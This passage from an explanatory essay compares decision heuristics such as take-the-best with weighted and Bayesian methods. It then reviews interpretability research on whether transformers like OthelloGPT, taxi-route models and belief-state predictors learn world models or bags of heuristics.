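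Take-the-best can go wrong when several weaker cues together outweigh a strong one. Suppose a garage adds $40,000 to the price of a house, a garden $30,000 and a fireplace $20,000, and houses are otherwise alike. House X has only a garage, and house Y has a garden and a fireplace. Take-the-best picks X as the more expensive because the garage is the best cue and only X has one. But Y is more expensive, because its garden and fireplace together add $50,000, while X's garage adds $40,000.

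In a second town, a garage adds $40,000, a garden $20,000 and a fireplace $10,000. A garage is worth more than a garden and a fireplace together, and a garden is worth more than a fireplace, so take-the-best and the weighted sum never disagree. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that the two strategies agree whenever no combination of less important cues can outweigh a more important one. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) review this result in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*.

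Even in the first town, the two rules are hard to tell apart. Three features allow eight kinds of house and therefore 28 pairs of different kinds. The rules agree on 27 of these pairs and disagree only on the pair X and Y.

### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a collection of specialised heuristics. They call a heuristic ecologically rational when it suits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. On this view, we can't judge a heuristic until we know where it will be used.

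*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball player catching a ball. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that such a player behaves as if he had solved the equations for the ball's path. Experiments suggest that players instead wait until the ball is high in the air, fix their gaze on it, and run at a speed that keeps the angle of gaze constant. This brings them to the landing place without estimating wind, spin or distance. The equations and the gaze rule both give the right destination, but only the gaze rule describes how the player gets there and implies that the method requires the ball to be high already.

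Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best against multiple regression and tallying on 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression weighs every cue and allows for overlap between cues. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option, giving them equal weight. Regression fitted the original data best, but take-the-best and tallying made better predictions about new cases on average. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per question, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Binz and colleagues describe the outcome as a tie between take-the-best and regression, so the safest conclusion is that ignoring most of the cues did not make predictions worse.

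Nick Chater and colleagues entered a small neural network and several other learning methods in the German cities contest. Take-the-best won or tied when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and lost when they learned from more. But the test included the training cities, which rewarded methods for remembering them. When Henry Brighton tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size. The networks were tiny by current standards, so we can't infer much about how a modern network would do.

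Knowing less can even help. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that the German cities a group of Chicago students recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Someone who recognises half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, will recognise exactly one city in about half the pairs and must guess on the rest:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

If the same person learned the names of all the other cities, recognition would no longer help them choose between any two, and their accuracy would fall to 50%.

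### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain these results by dividing a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we train the same method many times on different samples, bias is the difference between its average answer and the truth, and variance is how much its answers change from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictability that no method can remove.

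Suppose a baker opens a shop where customers will want 50 loaves a day on average, although the baker doesn't know this. Daily demand has a variance of 36. The baker could estimate the average from the shop's own sales. This estimate has no bias, but its variance is 36 divided by the number of days observed. The baker could instead ignore the shop's sales and use 48, the average for similar shops. That estimate has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. After four days, the shop's own average has an expected squared error of 9, so the baker does better to use 48. After 36 days, the expected squared error of the shop's average has fallen to 1, so it is now the better estimate.

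Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a place whose temperature over the year followed a cubic curve, then fitted other curves to 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve, though too simple to match the true pattern exactly, predicted better than a curve of degree 10, which could match the pattern but also fitted the noise.

Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how its cues overlap. Once the soccer-team cue has failed to separate two cities, for example, the validity of the university cue may change. A more thorough version recalculates each cue's validity at every step to allow for this. On the German cities, the recalculation lowered accuracy to roughly that of the neural network and the other complex methods, because it relied on estimates from too few cities.

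Simple rules don't always predict better on small samples. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which the cues were independent and no combination of weaker cues could outweigh a stronger one. Take-the-best had no bias there, but the thorough version still predicted better because its variance was lower. The better method can also change with the amount of data. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed one of the 20 datasets, on house prices. Take-the-best beat regression after learning from 20 comparisons between houses but lost after 100.

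### Choosing a tool

A set of heuristics is useful only to someone who picks the right one for the task. People seem to do this fairly well. In a study by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants who repeatedly chose between investments learned within minutes to rely on one attribute when it determined the better option, and to combine several when it did not. But weighing the effort and benefits of every strategy before each decision could take longer than using the most accurate one, and the person would also need a way to choose how to make the comparison.

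Some earlier theories avoided this problem by supposing that people learn which strategy works best on average. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), point out that an average ignores the differences between problems. They propose that people learn to predict how good each strategy's result will be and how long it will take from features they can see immediately, such as the number of options. As in their formula for the best heuristic, a strategy's value is the expected utility of its result minus a penalty for running it, which here depends on how long it takes.

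The ideal selector is the mapping from visible features to strategies that gives the highest average value over the problems that arise in the environment. Learning it requires trying some strategies that may turn out badly.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each second of thought subtracts 0.02 points. Take-the-best needs 2 seconds and is right 80% of the time when one cue dominates and 60% of the time otherwise. Adding up all the cues needs 8 seconds and is right 82% of the time on both kinds of problem.

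| Strategy | One cue dominates | No cue dominates | Average, if equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take-the-best | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Always add up the cues | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Choose by type of problem | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Someone who learned only the averages would have no reason to prefer either strategy. Choosing a strategy by problem type gains 0.05 per problem, as long as the person can recognise the type in less than 2.5 seconds.

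Lieder and Griffiths's model explained how people choose among sorting methods, which earlier theories could not, and also fitted findings on decisions and mental arithmetic. Four new experiments supported its predictions. They concluded that most heuristics are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that people gradually learn to use them more rationally. This is consistent with both the errors Tversky and Kahneman found and the successes Gigerenzer found, since the same heuristic can produce either.

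### Heuristics as extreme forms of Bayesian inference

Parpart and colleagues dispute Gigerenzer's claim that ignoring information is itself an advantage. They use Bayesian mathematics to explain why heuristics work, although two of them, Jones and Love, had criticised Bayesian models of the mind in 2011.

They started from ridge regression, which chooses the weights of the cues to minimise

squared error on the training data + θ × sum of the squared weights

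The number θ sets the strength of a prior belief that the weights are small. When θ is zero, the method is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink toward zero. If the model is also given the direction of each cue in advance, the weights become equal as they shrink. Only their relative sizes affect a comparison between two options, so in the limit the method is tallying. A tallier therefore behaves like a Bayesian who is so sure the cues are equally useful that no data could change this belief.

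The derivation of take-the-best uses a different prior, which reduces the influence of overlap between cues and, at infinite strength, removes it completely. The derivation also requires the rule that the strongest cue decides. With a rule that counts cues instead, the same prior produces tallying.

Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of each prior on the 20 datasets from the earlier contest. A prior of intermediate strength did best on every dataset. They concluded that the best solution uses all the relevant information but gives it limited weight. The baker can do the same by mixing the shop's own sales with the trade average:

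| Days observed | Error using own sales | Error using trade average | Error of best mixture | Weight on own sales in best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 31% |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 36 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 80% |

The best mixture always has the lowest expected error, but the baker has to know how much weight to use. A baker who puts 80% of the weight on the shop's own sales after only four days has an expected squared error of 5.9, and would do better using the trade average alone. Gigerenzer's claim is false of the best possible method, but it can still hold for a person who doesn't know the right prior and has little data to learn it from. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people use heuristics or something closer to the intermediate methods, and the two might produce very similar choices.

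Binz and colleagues asked where heuristics come from. They built a model that uses meta-learning, which means that it trains on many related problems to learn how to approach new ones. It also has to use its computational resources efficiently. They did not give it any heuristics, but it developed them when the environment suited them. When the model was given the cues' order of importance, it learned to decide by the most important one. When it was given only which way each cue pointed, it learned to weight them equally, and when it was given neither, it learned a separate weight for each cue.

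Earlier experiments had produced mixed evidence on whether people use heuristics. Binz and colleagues suggest this is because the experiments gave people different kinds of knowledge about the cues. In their own three experiments, the vast majority of participants used a heuristic where the model predicted one. These heuristics are simple rules, but they also result from a search for the best use of limited computation, so finding a simple rule inside a system doesn't count against a resource-rational explanation of it.

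### When the environment changes

People may use the same rule for different reasons, and the reason affects what they do next. Suppose three estate agents in the first town all use take-the-best to predict which of two houses will sell for more. All three are right about the 27 pairs on which take-the-best agrees with the weighted sum.

Ruth knows what each feature adds to the price, but she is usually in a hurry, so she uses her rule as a deliberate approximation. If she has more time, or a client has a lot of money at stake, she will add up the values and choose house Y over house X. If garages lose their appeal, she can reorder her cues or give up the rule, because she knows what it approximates.

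Omar learned his trade in the second town, where take-the-best was the best rule because it was as accurate as the full sum and quicker. Extra time won't help him choose between X and Y. He will keep choosing X until he has seen enough local sales to learn that prices work differently here. Anyone who knows the prices in both towns can predict this mistake and that he would make no mistakes if he moved back.

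Lena learned in the first town, from sales records that happened to include no pair of houses like X and Y. Her rule is an accident of the training data and depends on a shortcut, like the register that charged $6 for bread. She can make her first mistake as soon as someone asks her about such a pair, even if house prices haven't changed. We could not have predicted the mistake from the town's prices alone. The weighted sum fitted her records just as well, so we would also need to know what was missing from them and why she settled on her rule instead.

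## What counts as a world model and what counts as a bag of heuristics

Ruth is the only one of the three estate agents with anything like a model of the local housing market. Researchers want to know whether a neural network is more like her or more like Lena, whose rule happened to fit her records. They sometimes disagree even about a network they have all studied, because they mean different things by "world model" and "bag of heuristics".

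### A definition based on the network's internals

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to make the term precise after hearing heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner, whose network receives camera pictures of a living room and controls the motors. The room is the world, and the robot's position on a floor plan is a simplified version of it. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover that position from the activations:

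probe(activations when the room is in state w) = robot's position in state w

Researchers must decide in advance which functions count as simple, because a flexible enough probe could compute the result itself instead of reading it from the network. The equation rarely holds exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.

This is a modest standard, because the network has to represent the current state of the world but doesn't have to predict what would happen if the robot turned left. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Li and colleagues count this single neuron as a model of one small part of the world, the reviewer's mood. Melanie Mitchell sets a higher standard, describing world models as compressed models that capture cause and effect and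 that a mind can run as simulations.

Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out trivial cases. The state should not be as easy to read from the network's input as from its internal activations. For example, tables of how often words appear near one another already roughly show which capital belongs to which country, so a probe that finds such facts in a language model may have found something that was already in the data. The state should also not be easy to read from the output. It is unsurprising to find the reviewer's mood represented in a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative, because the task requires it.

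They also want evidence that the state affects the output. Radford's group provided this by fixing the value of their neuron. The network wrote negative reviews when the value was zero and positive ones when it was one.

A program can make accurate predictions without having a world model. For example, it could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a huge table, but Li and colleagues would not call this a model of the game.

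### The heuristics hypothesis

In October 2024 a writer called Sodium posted *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Sodium's "heuristics hypothesis" is that we can usefully describe everything a network computes as a large number of heuristics, with each layer using the results of earlier ones. Sodium also suggests, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them could be enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

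Sodium defines a heuristic as a simple, local, understandable function, such as a logical condition, a piece of arithmetic or the retrieval of a fact. Such a function can be right every time. Adding two digits would qualify, so even the cash register that adds up the prices would be a bag of heuristics. If a heuristic is instead a rule that ignores some of the relevant information, only the register that charges $6 for bread is a bag of heuristics.

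The hypothesis is compatible with world models, which Sodium expects networks to build out of heuristics. But it rules out very little, since Sodium concedes that we can break nearly any computation into heuristics if there is no limit on the size of the bag. Sodium replies that we can at least test whether people will be able to understand the pieces. But we may understand the pieces and still not understand the network. Every logic gate in a computer chip is easy to understand, yet nobody could work out what a program does from a list of a billion gates.

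The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis becomes informative once it limits what each rule can do. If a network uses a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm, each rule should cover only some cases. For instance, a rule for one corner of a game board should be useless in another corner. Researchers can look inside the network for rules with this limited scope.

### Four tests

Someone who claims that a network has a world model may have any of four tests in mind:

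1. A simple probe can read the state of the world from the network's activations.
2. The network uses this state, so editing it changes the output to match.
3. An equally simple probe could not have read the state from the input.
4. The network treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the behavioural criterion that a model should treat equivalent histories equally, and tested it using only a model's outputs. Li and colleagues do not require a model to meet this criterion, and the tic-tac-toe table meets it perfectly without an internal board.

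### Compression and distinction in a five-storey building

Vafa and colleagues studied worlds that are finite automata. An automaton has a limited number of states, and each legal move leads from one state to exactly one next state. One example is a lift in a five-storey building, which starts on floor 1 and has the moves "up" and "down". A model is given only the list of moves so far and has to predict which moves can follow.

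A model that can't tell floors 2, 3 and 4 apart will usually pass the obvious test, which is whether its next move is legal, because both moves are legal on all three floors. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that always assigns equal probability to all seven moves will produce a legal move in more than 99% of states, though it has no information about the board.

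Longer sequences reveal the difference. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s implies that for any two distinct states of an automaton in its simplest form, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. For example, three moves up are legal from floor 2 but not from floor 3.

Suppose a model has learned to count only the lift's upward moves and to allow four of them in total. This shortcut works as long as the lift only goes up.

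Sequence compression tests pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The histories "up" and "up, up, down" both end on floor 2, so the same moves are legal after each. But the shortcut allows three more upward moves after "up" and only two after "up, up, down". A pair scores 0 if there is any such discrepancy and 1 otherwise.

Sequence distinction tests pairs that lead to different states. The history "up, up, down" ends on floor 2 and "up, up" ends on floor 3. The shortcut has counted two upward moves in both cases, so it allows the same continuations and misses the fact that a third upward move is possible only from floor 2. Vafa and colleagues measure two things here:

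recall = real differences that the model respects / all real differences

precision = differences the model makes that are real / all differences the model makes

The shortcut's recall for this pair is 0. It can also distinguish histories that lead to the same state, which lowers its precision. For example, "up, up" and "up, up, up, down" both end on floor 3, where two more upward moves are legal, but the shortcut allows two after the first history and only one after the second. A test of the next move alone would have found no error after any of these histories.

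### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers that were trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan and were not shown a map. They generated routes between real pickup and drop-off points on a map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

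The models did very well by the usual standards. On pairs of places not seen in training, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the activations. The same kind of probe was right only 10% of the time on an untrained transformer, so most of this information was not easy to read from the input alone.

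| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low recall of the shortest-path models is not strong evidence of a bad map, because a driver with a perfect map who only took the shortest route would also refuse many legal continuations. But that driver would behave the same way at an intersection regardless of how the car got there, and would have no trouble with a detour.

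The researchers therefore forced detours on the models by replacing the chosen turn, with a fixed probability at each step, with another legal turn that still left a possible route to the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. It fell to 8% with a 10% chance and to zero with a 50% chance. The near-total failure came at the higher rates, and the researchers closed no streets, although Quanta Magazine described the experiment as blocking 1% of them.

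At the 1% detour rate, a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail. The training routes averaged about 41 tokens, so only about a third of routes of that length would include a detour, yet 31% of all routes failed.

The model trained on random walks handled detours far better, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when up to half its turns were replaced. Yet it had failed the compression test on half the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of its routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the result. In this experiment, a model's distinction scores predicted how it would handle detours better than its compression score or its implied map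 did.

The scores also depend on the threshold for accepting a move. In the main results, a model accepts a move if it assigns that move a probability above 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% raises the random-walk model's compression score to 0.79, while its distinction scores stay at 0.97 or higher. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold they tried. That is true if coherence requires perfect scores, but how far this model falls short depends a good deal on the threshold.

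They found a similar gap in chatbots. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about seating three people but scored only 0.21 for compression. It often judged a new statement differently after two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible. The method needs a known automaton, and it doesn't extend directly to planetary orbits, which change continuously, or to worlds with hidden states, where an ideal observer would hold a belief state.

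### The Othello network

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its predicted moves were legal more than 99% of the time. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the network's predictions changed to suit the new position.

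Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while small neural networks used as probes had error rates as low as 1.7% (reviewed in Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*). The need for non-linear probes left open the possibility that the probes were computing much of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model.

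Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler reading later that year. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, so they trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. From the end of the fourth layer onward, these probes were more than 99% accurate. A little algebra explains why the earlier ones had failed. Let turn be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is, and let owner be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. Then a black disc has colour 1 and a white disc has colour −1:

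colour = turn × owner

A linear probe can add activations but not multiply them, so it can't compute the colour from these two quantities. It could have read the board easily if it had been trained to predict a different description of it. A probe's failure may therefore reflect the chosen description of the world more than the network.

In Othello, discs never leave the board, so a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when someone has played there, and a probe could read this directly from the list of moves. But who owns a disc also depends on every capture since it was placed. So OthelloGPT's representation of "mine" and "yours" is much better evidence of a learned world model than its representation of empty squares.

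OthelloGPT also treats equivalent histories alike when it is trained on random legal games, but not when it is trained on championship games. Vafa and colleagues tested both versions. The random-game version scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The championship version scored 0.00 for compression, with a distinction recall of 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the random-game version still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, and the championship version completed 5%. Expert players avoid most legal positions, much as shortest routes avoid most legal turns, so training on championship games may have done little to make the network track the board in general.

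### Local rules inside a good model

OthelloGPT passes all four tests when it is trained on random games, but it doesn't update its board entirely by a general procedure, as a person would. In 2024 a team including Jennifer Lin and Adam Karvonen found that it uses some rules that work at only one place on the board. For example, if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer pushes the internal board toward showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs before, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

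Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a small decision tree, a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R-squared above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with their decision trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they deleted the neurons instead.

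They also tested individual rules by choosing, for each square, one line of discs that would make a move there legal and deleting the neurons that seemed to detect that line. Outside the central area of the board, the move's probability fell by more than 90% in 34% of the positions where that line made it legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different line did. The rules clearly matter, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability up.

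These results concern different parts of the computation. The neurons in layer 5 mostly use the internal board to find legal moves, so local rules there are consistent with a world model and even depend on one. The evidence that local rules also compute the board comes mainly from earlier layers, where Singh and colleagues found fewer neurons that fit simple rules. They cite a 2025 study that found circuits for flipping discs that work across the whole board rather than by local rules. Sodium also points out that simple heuristics are easier for researchers to find than complex structures, so published findings probably exaggerate the share of heuristics.

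A transformer's design may explain some of the untidiness. A person following a game remembers the last position and changes a few discs after each move. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a transformer can't easily do this. An attention head in layer 3 can use only what was available to layer 3 at earlier moves, but the finished board appears in later layers. The network must largely recompute the board after every move, in a handful of layers. Applying many rules in parallel could be a good way to do this with limited computation, although nobody has shown that it is the best.

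### The same facts, different verdicts

| System | State can be read | State is used | Not trivially in the input | Equivalent histories treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OthelloGPT, random games | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ownership of discs | Nearly always |
| Taxi model, random walks | Yes | Not tested | Probably | About half the time |
| Taxi model, shortest paths | Yes | Not tested | Probably | Rarely |
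| Tic-tac-toe lookup table | No | No | Does not apply | Always |

Two researchers could accept every entry in this table and still disagree about which systems have a world model. One who cares only about behaviour would say that the lookup table has one and the shortest-path taxi model doesn't. One who cares about internals would say the reverse, at least if the location that can be read from the taxi model's internals affects which turns it makes.

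People also disagree about whether OthelloGPT has a world model. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called it "a compelling demonstration" that language models build world models. Mitchell sees its patchwork of rules as a reason for doubt, because she expects a world model to be compressed. Li and colleagues say the network has a world model and also uses "brittle heuristics." Sodium thinks we can say that OthelloGPT has learned a world model and ignore how it works. But when a network has an imperfect model of a more complicated world, Sodium thinks we need to look at the individual heuristics, because they would show where the model fails.

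Someone who says OthelloGPT has a world model and someone who says it uses a bag of heuristics can agree on every measurement. "World model" describes what the network represents and how that affects its moves, while "bag of heuristics" describes how it arrives at the representation. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different predictions. If we know only that the network tracks the board, we should expect legal moves in any position. If we also know that it relies on thousands of local rules, we should expect occasional mistakes where the rules conflict or none of them applies, and we can look for those positions.

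### Does a bag of heuristics rule out understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz propose three tiers of machine understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. A model has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of this is OthelloGPT. A model has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a procedure that produces them all, as one small network did for addition on a clock face.

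Language models tend to solve a problem with several mechanisms at once, many of them crude. When Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes all sports more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. Either pathway would be unreliable alone, but together they give the right answer.

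Philosophers have often held that the deepest understanding explains many facts with few principles, and a large set of crude mechanisms seems to fall short of this ideal. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people need simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules in mind at once. A language model can handle that many, so simplicity may not be necessary for every kind of understanding.

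This answer explains why people prefer simple principles, but such principles also cover new cases, as addition does for the shopkeeper. Beckmann and Queloz list generalisation and compression as the two marks of principled understanding. A model that generalises without compressing would be a good case for their view, and the random-game OthelloGPT comes close, since it plays legally even after many forced moves. But the taxi model failed after one wrong turn, which shows that a swarm of rules can also be much less general than it seems. Networks are also constrained by their fixed number of layers, and Beckmann and Queloz note that penalising large weights in training can push a network toward a single general procedure.

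### Is a world model enough for understanding?

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even a perfect world model would not amount to human understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They claim only that a world model is not enough to establish that an AI system understands, not that AI systems cannot understand.

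Their clearest example is Douglas Hofstadter's imagined computer made of dominoes. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input, and the computer tests whether 641 has any divisors. One domino elsewhere never falls. With a model that tracks each domino, we can see that none of its neighbours fell, and that none of their neighbours did either. The illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime, which a list of standing and fallen dominoes doesn't include.

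Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematics. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who check every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier's famous one-sentence proof is easy to check, but many mathematicians find it hard to understand. In physics, Gupta and Pruthi follow Karl Popper's account of Niels Bohr's atomic theory. Bohr restricted electrons to certain orbits to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. On Popper's view, someone could picture the orbits perfectly and still not understand the theory, because they didn't know what problem it solved.

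A defender of world models could reply that "641 is prime" might itself be one of the states. Gupta and Pruthi object that if we can add any abstract idea to the states, no failure could count against the theory. Sodium's hypothesis has the same weakness if it sets no limit on the bag of heuristics.

But Li and colleagues already offer a way to limit what counts as a world model. Suppose a network learns to predict the domino computer. Before looking inside the network, researchers could specify a linear probe for whether the input is prime. They could then check that an equally simple probe can't find this in the input itself, and test whether editing what the first probe finds changes which dominoes the network predicts will fall. This experiment could refute the claim that the network represents primality.

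The domino example is therefore best read as an argument about levels of description. A complete account of the dominoes belongs to Marr's lowest level, and primality belongs to the top one. A network might represent either or both, but someone using primality could predict the domino computer's answer for a new number much faster. The example from Bohr's theory is less convincing as a general test, because it makes understanding depend partly on knowing the history of a problem. Gupta and Pruthi accept that this is one view of understanding among several.

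## Comparing internal states with an ideal Bayesian observer

In the tests on taxi routes and Othello games, the list of moves determines the exact state of the world. In many other worlds, the history leaves the state uncertain, so even a perfect predictor can only assign a probability to each possible state. Researchers who build such a world themselves can calculate the correct probabilities after every sequence and compare them with a network's activations.

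Researchers usually build a hidden Markov model with a few hidden states. At each step, the model produces a token and may move to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose each day is wet (state A) or dry (state B), and tomorrow's weather matches today's with probability 0.9. Someone in a windowless office sees only whether a colleague arrives with an umbrella (token "a") or without one (token "b"). The colleague brings an umbrella on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days.

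An ideal observer of this process holds a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state after all the tokens so far. When a new token x arrives, the observer updates it:

new belief = (old belief × T(x)) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T(x))

T(x) is a table of the probabilities of producing x and moving from each state to each state, including itself. For "a", an umbrella, a wet day leads to another wet day with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and to a dry day with probability 0.08. A dry day leads to a wet day with probability 0.02 and to another dry day with probability 0.18. An observer who starts at 50% for each state gets 0.37 for A (wet) and 0.13 for B (dry). Dividing 0.37 by their sum, 0.5, gives a probability of 0.74 that tomorrow is wet. A second umbrella raises this to 0.835 and a third to 0.862. More umbrellas can't raise it above 0.872, because the weather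 may change overnight.

### The same shape inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict tokens from processes like this. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The ideal beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the ideal beliefs from the network's residual stream, which had 64 numbers, and the predictions formed the same fractal.

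The fractal emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every input at the centre of the triangle, so a linear probe can't produce this fractal from just any large set of numbers.

Mess3 can't show whether the network represents anything beyond next-token probabilities, because those probabilities already determine the belief. The researchers therefore also used a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. This process has 36 distinct belief states, and many of them share a next-token prediction.

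The network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal states matched the distances between ideal beliefs with an R-squared of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. But the probe could recover the beliefs only from the activations of all the layers together.

A network can predict well without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without doing so. The match between a trained network's internal states and the ideal observer's beliefs is therefore a finding about what training produces. It shows where the network represents the beliefs, but not how it computes them.

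### Updating without a loop

The update rule works one token at a time, since each belief depends on the one before it. An attention layer processes all positions at once, so it can't wait for the previous answer. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what it could do instead if it had to treat each past token separately. It could start from the probability of A before any tokens arrive and add a correction for each one:

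sum of corrections = P(A) + Σ [P(A | that token alone) − P(A)]

In the umbrella example, P(A) is 0.5. Today's umbrella alone raises it to 0.74, a correction of 0.24. Yesterday's umbrella is weaker evidence about tomorrow because the weather has had another night to change, so its correction is 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192. Each further day back multiplies the correction by 0.8 again.

| Tokens, oldest first | Ideal probability of A | Sum of corrections |
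|---|---|---|
| a | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| b a | 0.567 | 0.548 |
| a a | 0.835 | 0.932 |
| a a a | 0.862 | 1.086 |
| a, repeated forever | 0.872 | 1.700 |

The sum is too high when the tokens agree, because each correction starts from 0.5 as if there were no other evidence. After three umbrellas it is above 1, so it isn't a probability and the network has to process it further. The sums in the last column still rise in the same order as the ideal values, so a single curve could convert each sum into the ideal value. An MLP can apply such a curve because the only input it needs is the sum at the current position.

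Piotrowski and colleagues found roughly this in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Just after the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the ideal one and closely matched the formula. After the MLP, they formed the ideal fractal. Attention to earlier tokens decreased with distance at the rate implied by the process's transition probabilities, and it hardly depended on which tokens they were.

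The theory also predicted that networks with one attention head would have trouble with some versions of Mess3. In these versions, the hidden state changes so often that a token's correction switches sign with each step back. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head can't produce alternating corrections. Networks with one head did do worse, and a second head solved the problem. The ideal belief alone gives no reason to expect this, because it is the same however many heads a network has.

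The formula fits less well when each token reveals a lot about the hidden state, and the researchers cannot fully explain the conversion the MLP performs. They also got the direction of the token embeddings wrong at the first two positions and do not know why.

### Separate beliefs for separate parts

Most worlds contain many things that change at once, and the size of a complete belief about them grows exponentially with their number. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. A joint belief assigns a probability to each combination, which takes 242 numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. An observer who tracks the five processes separately needs two numbers for each, or ten in total. The separate beliefs contain the same information as the joint belief if the processes are independent given the observed tokens.

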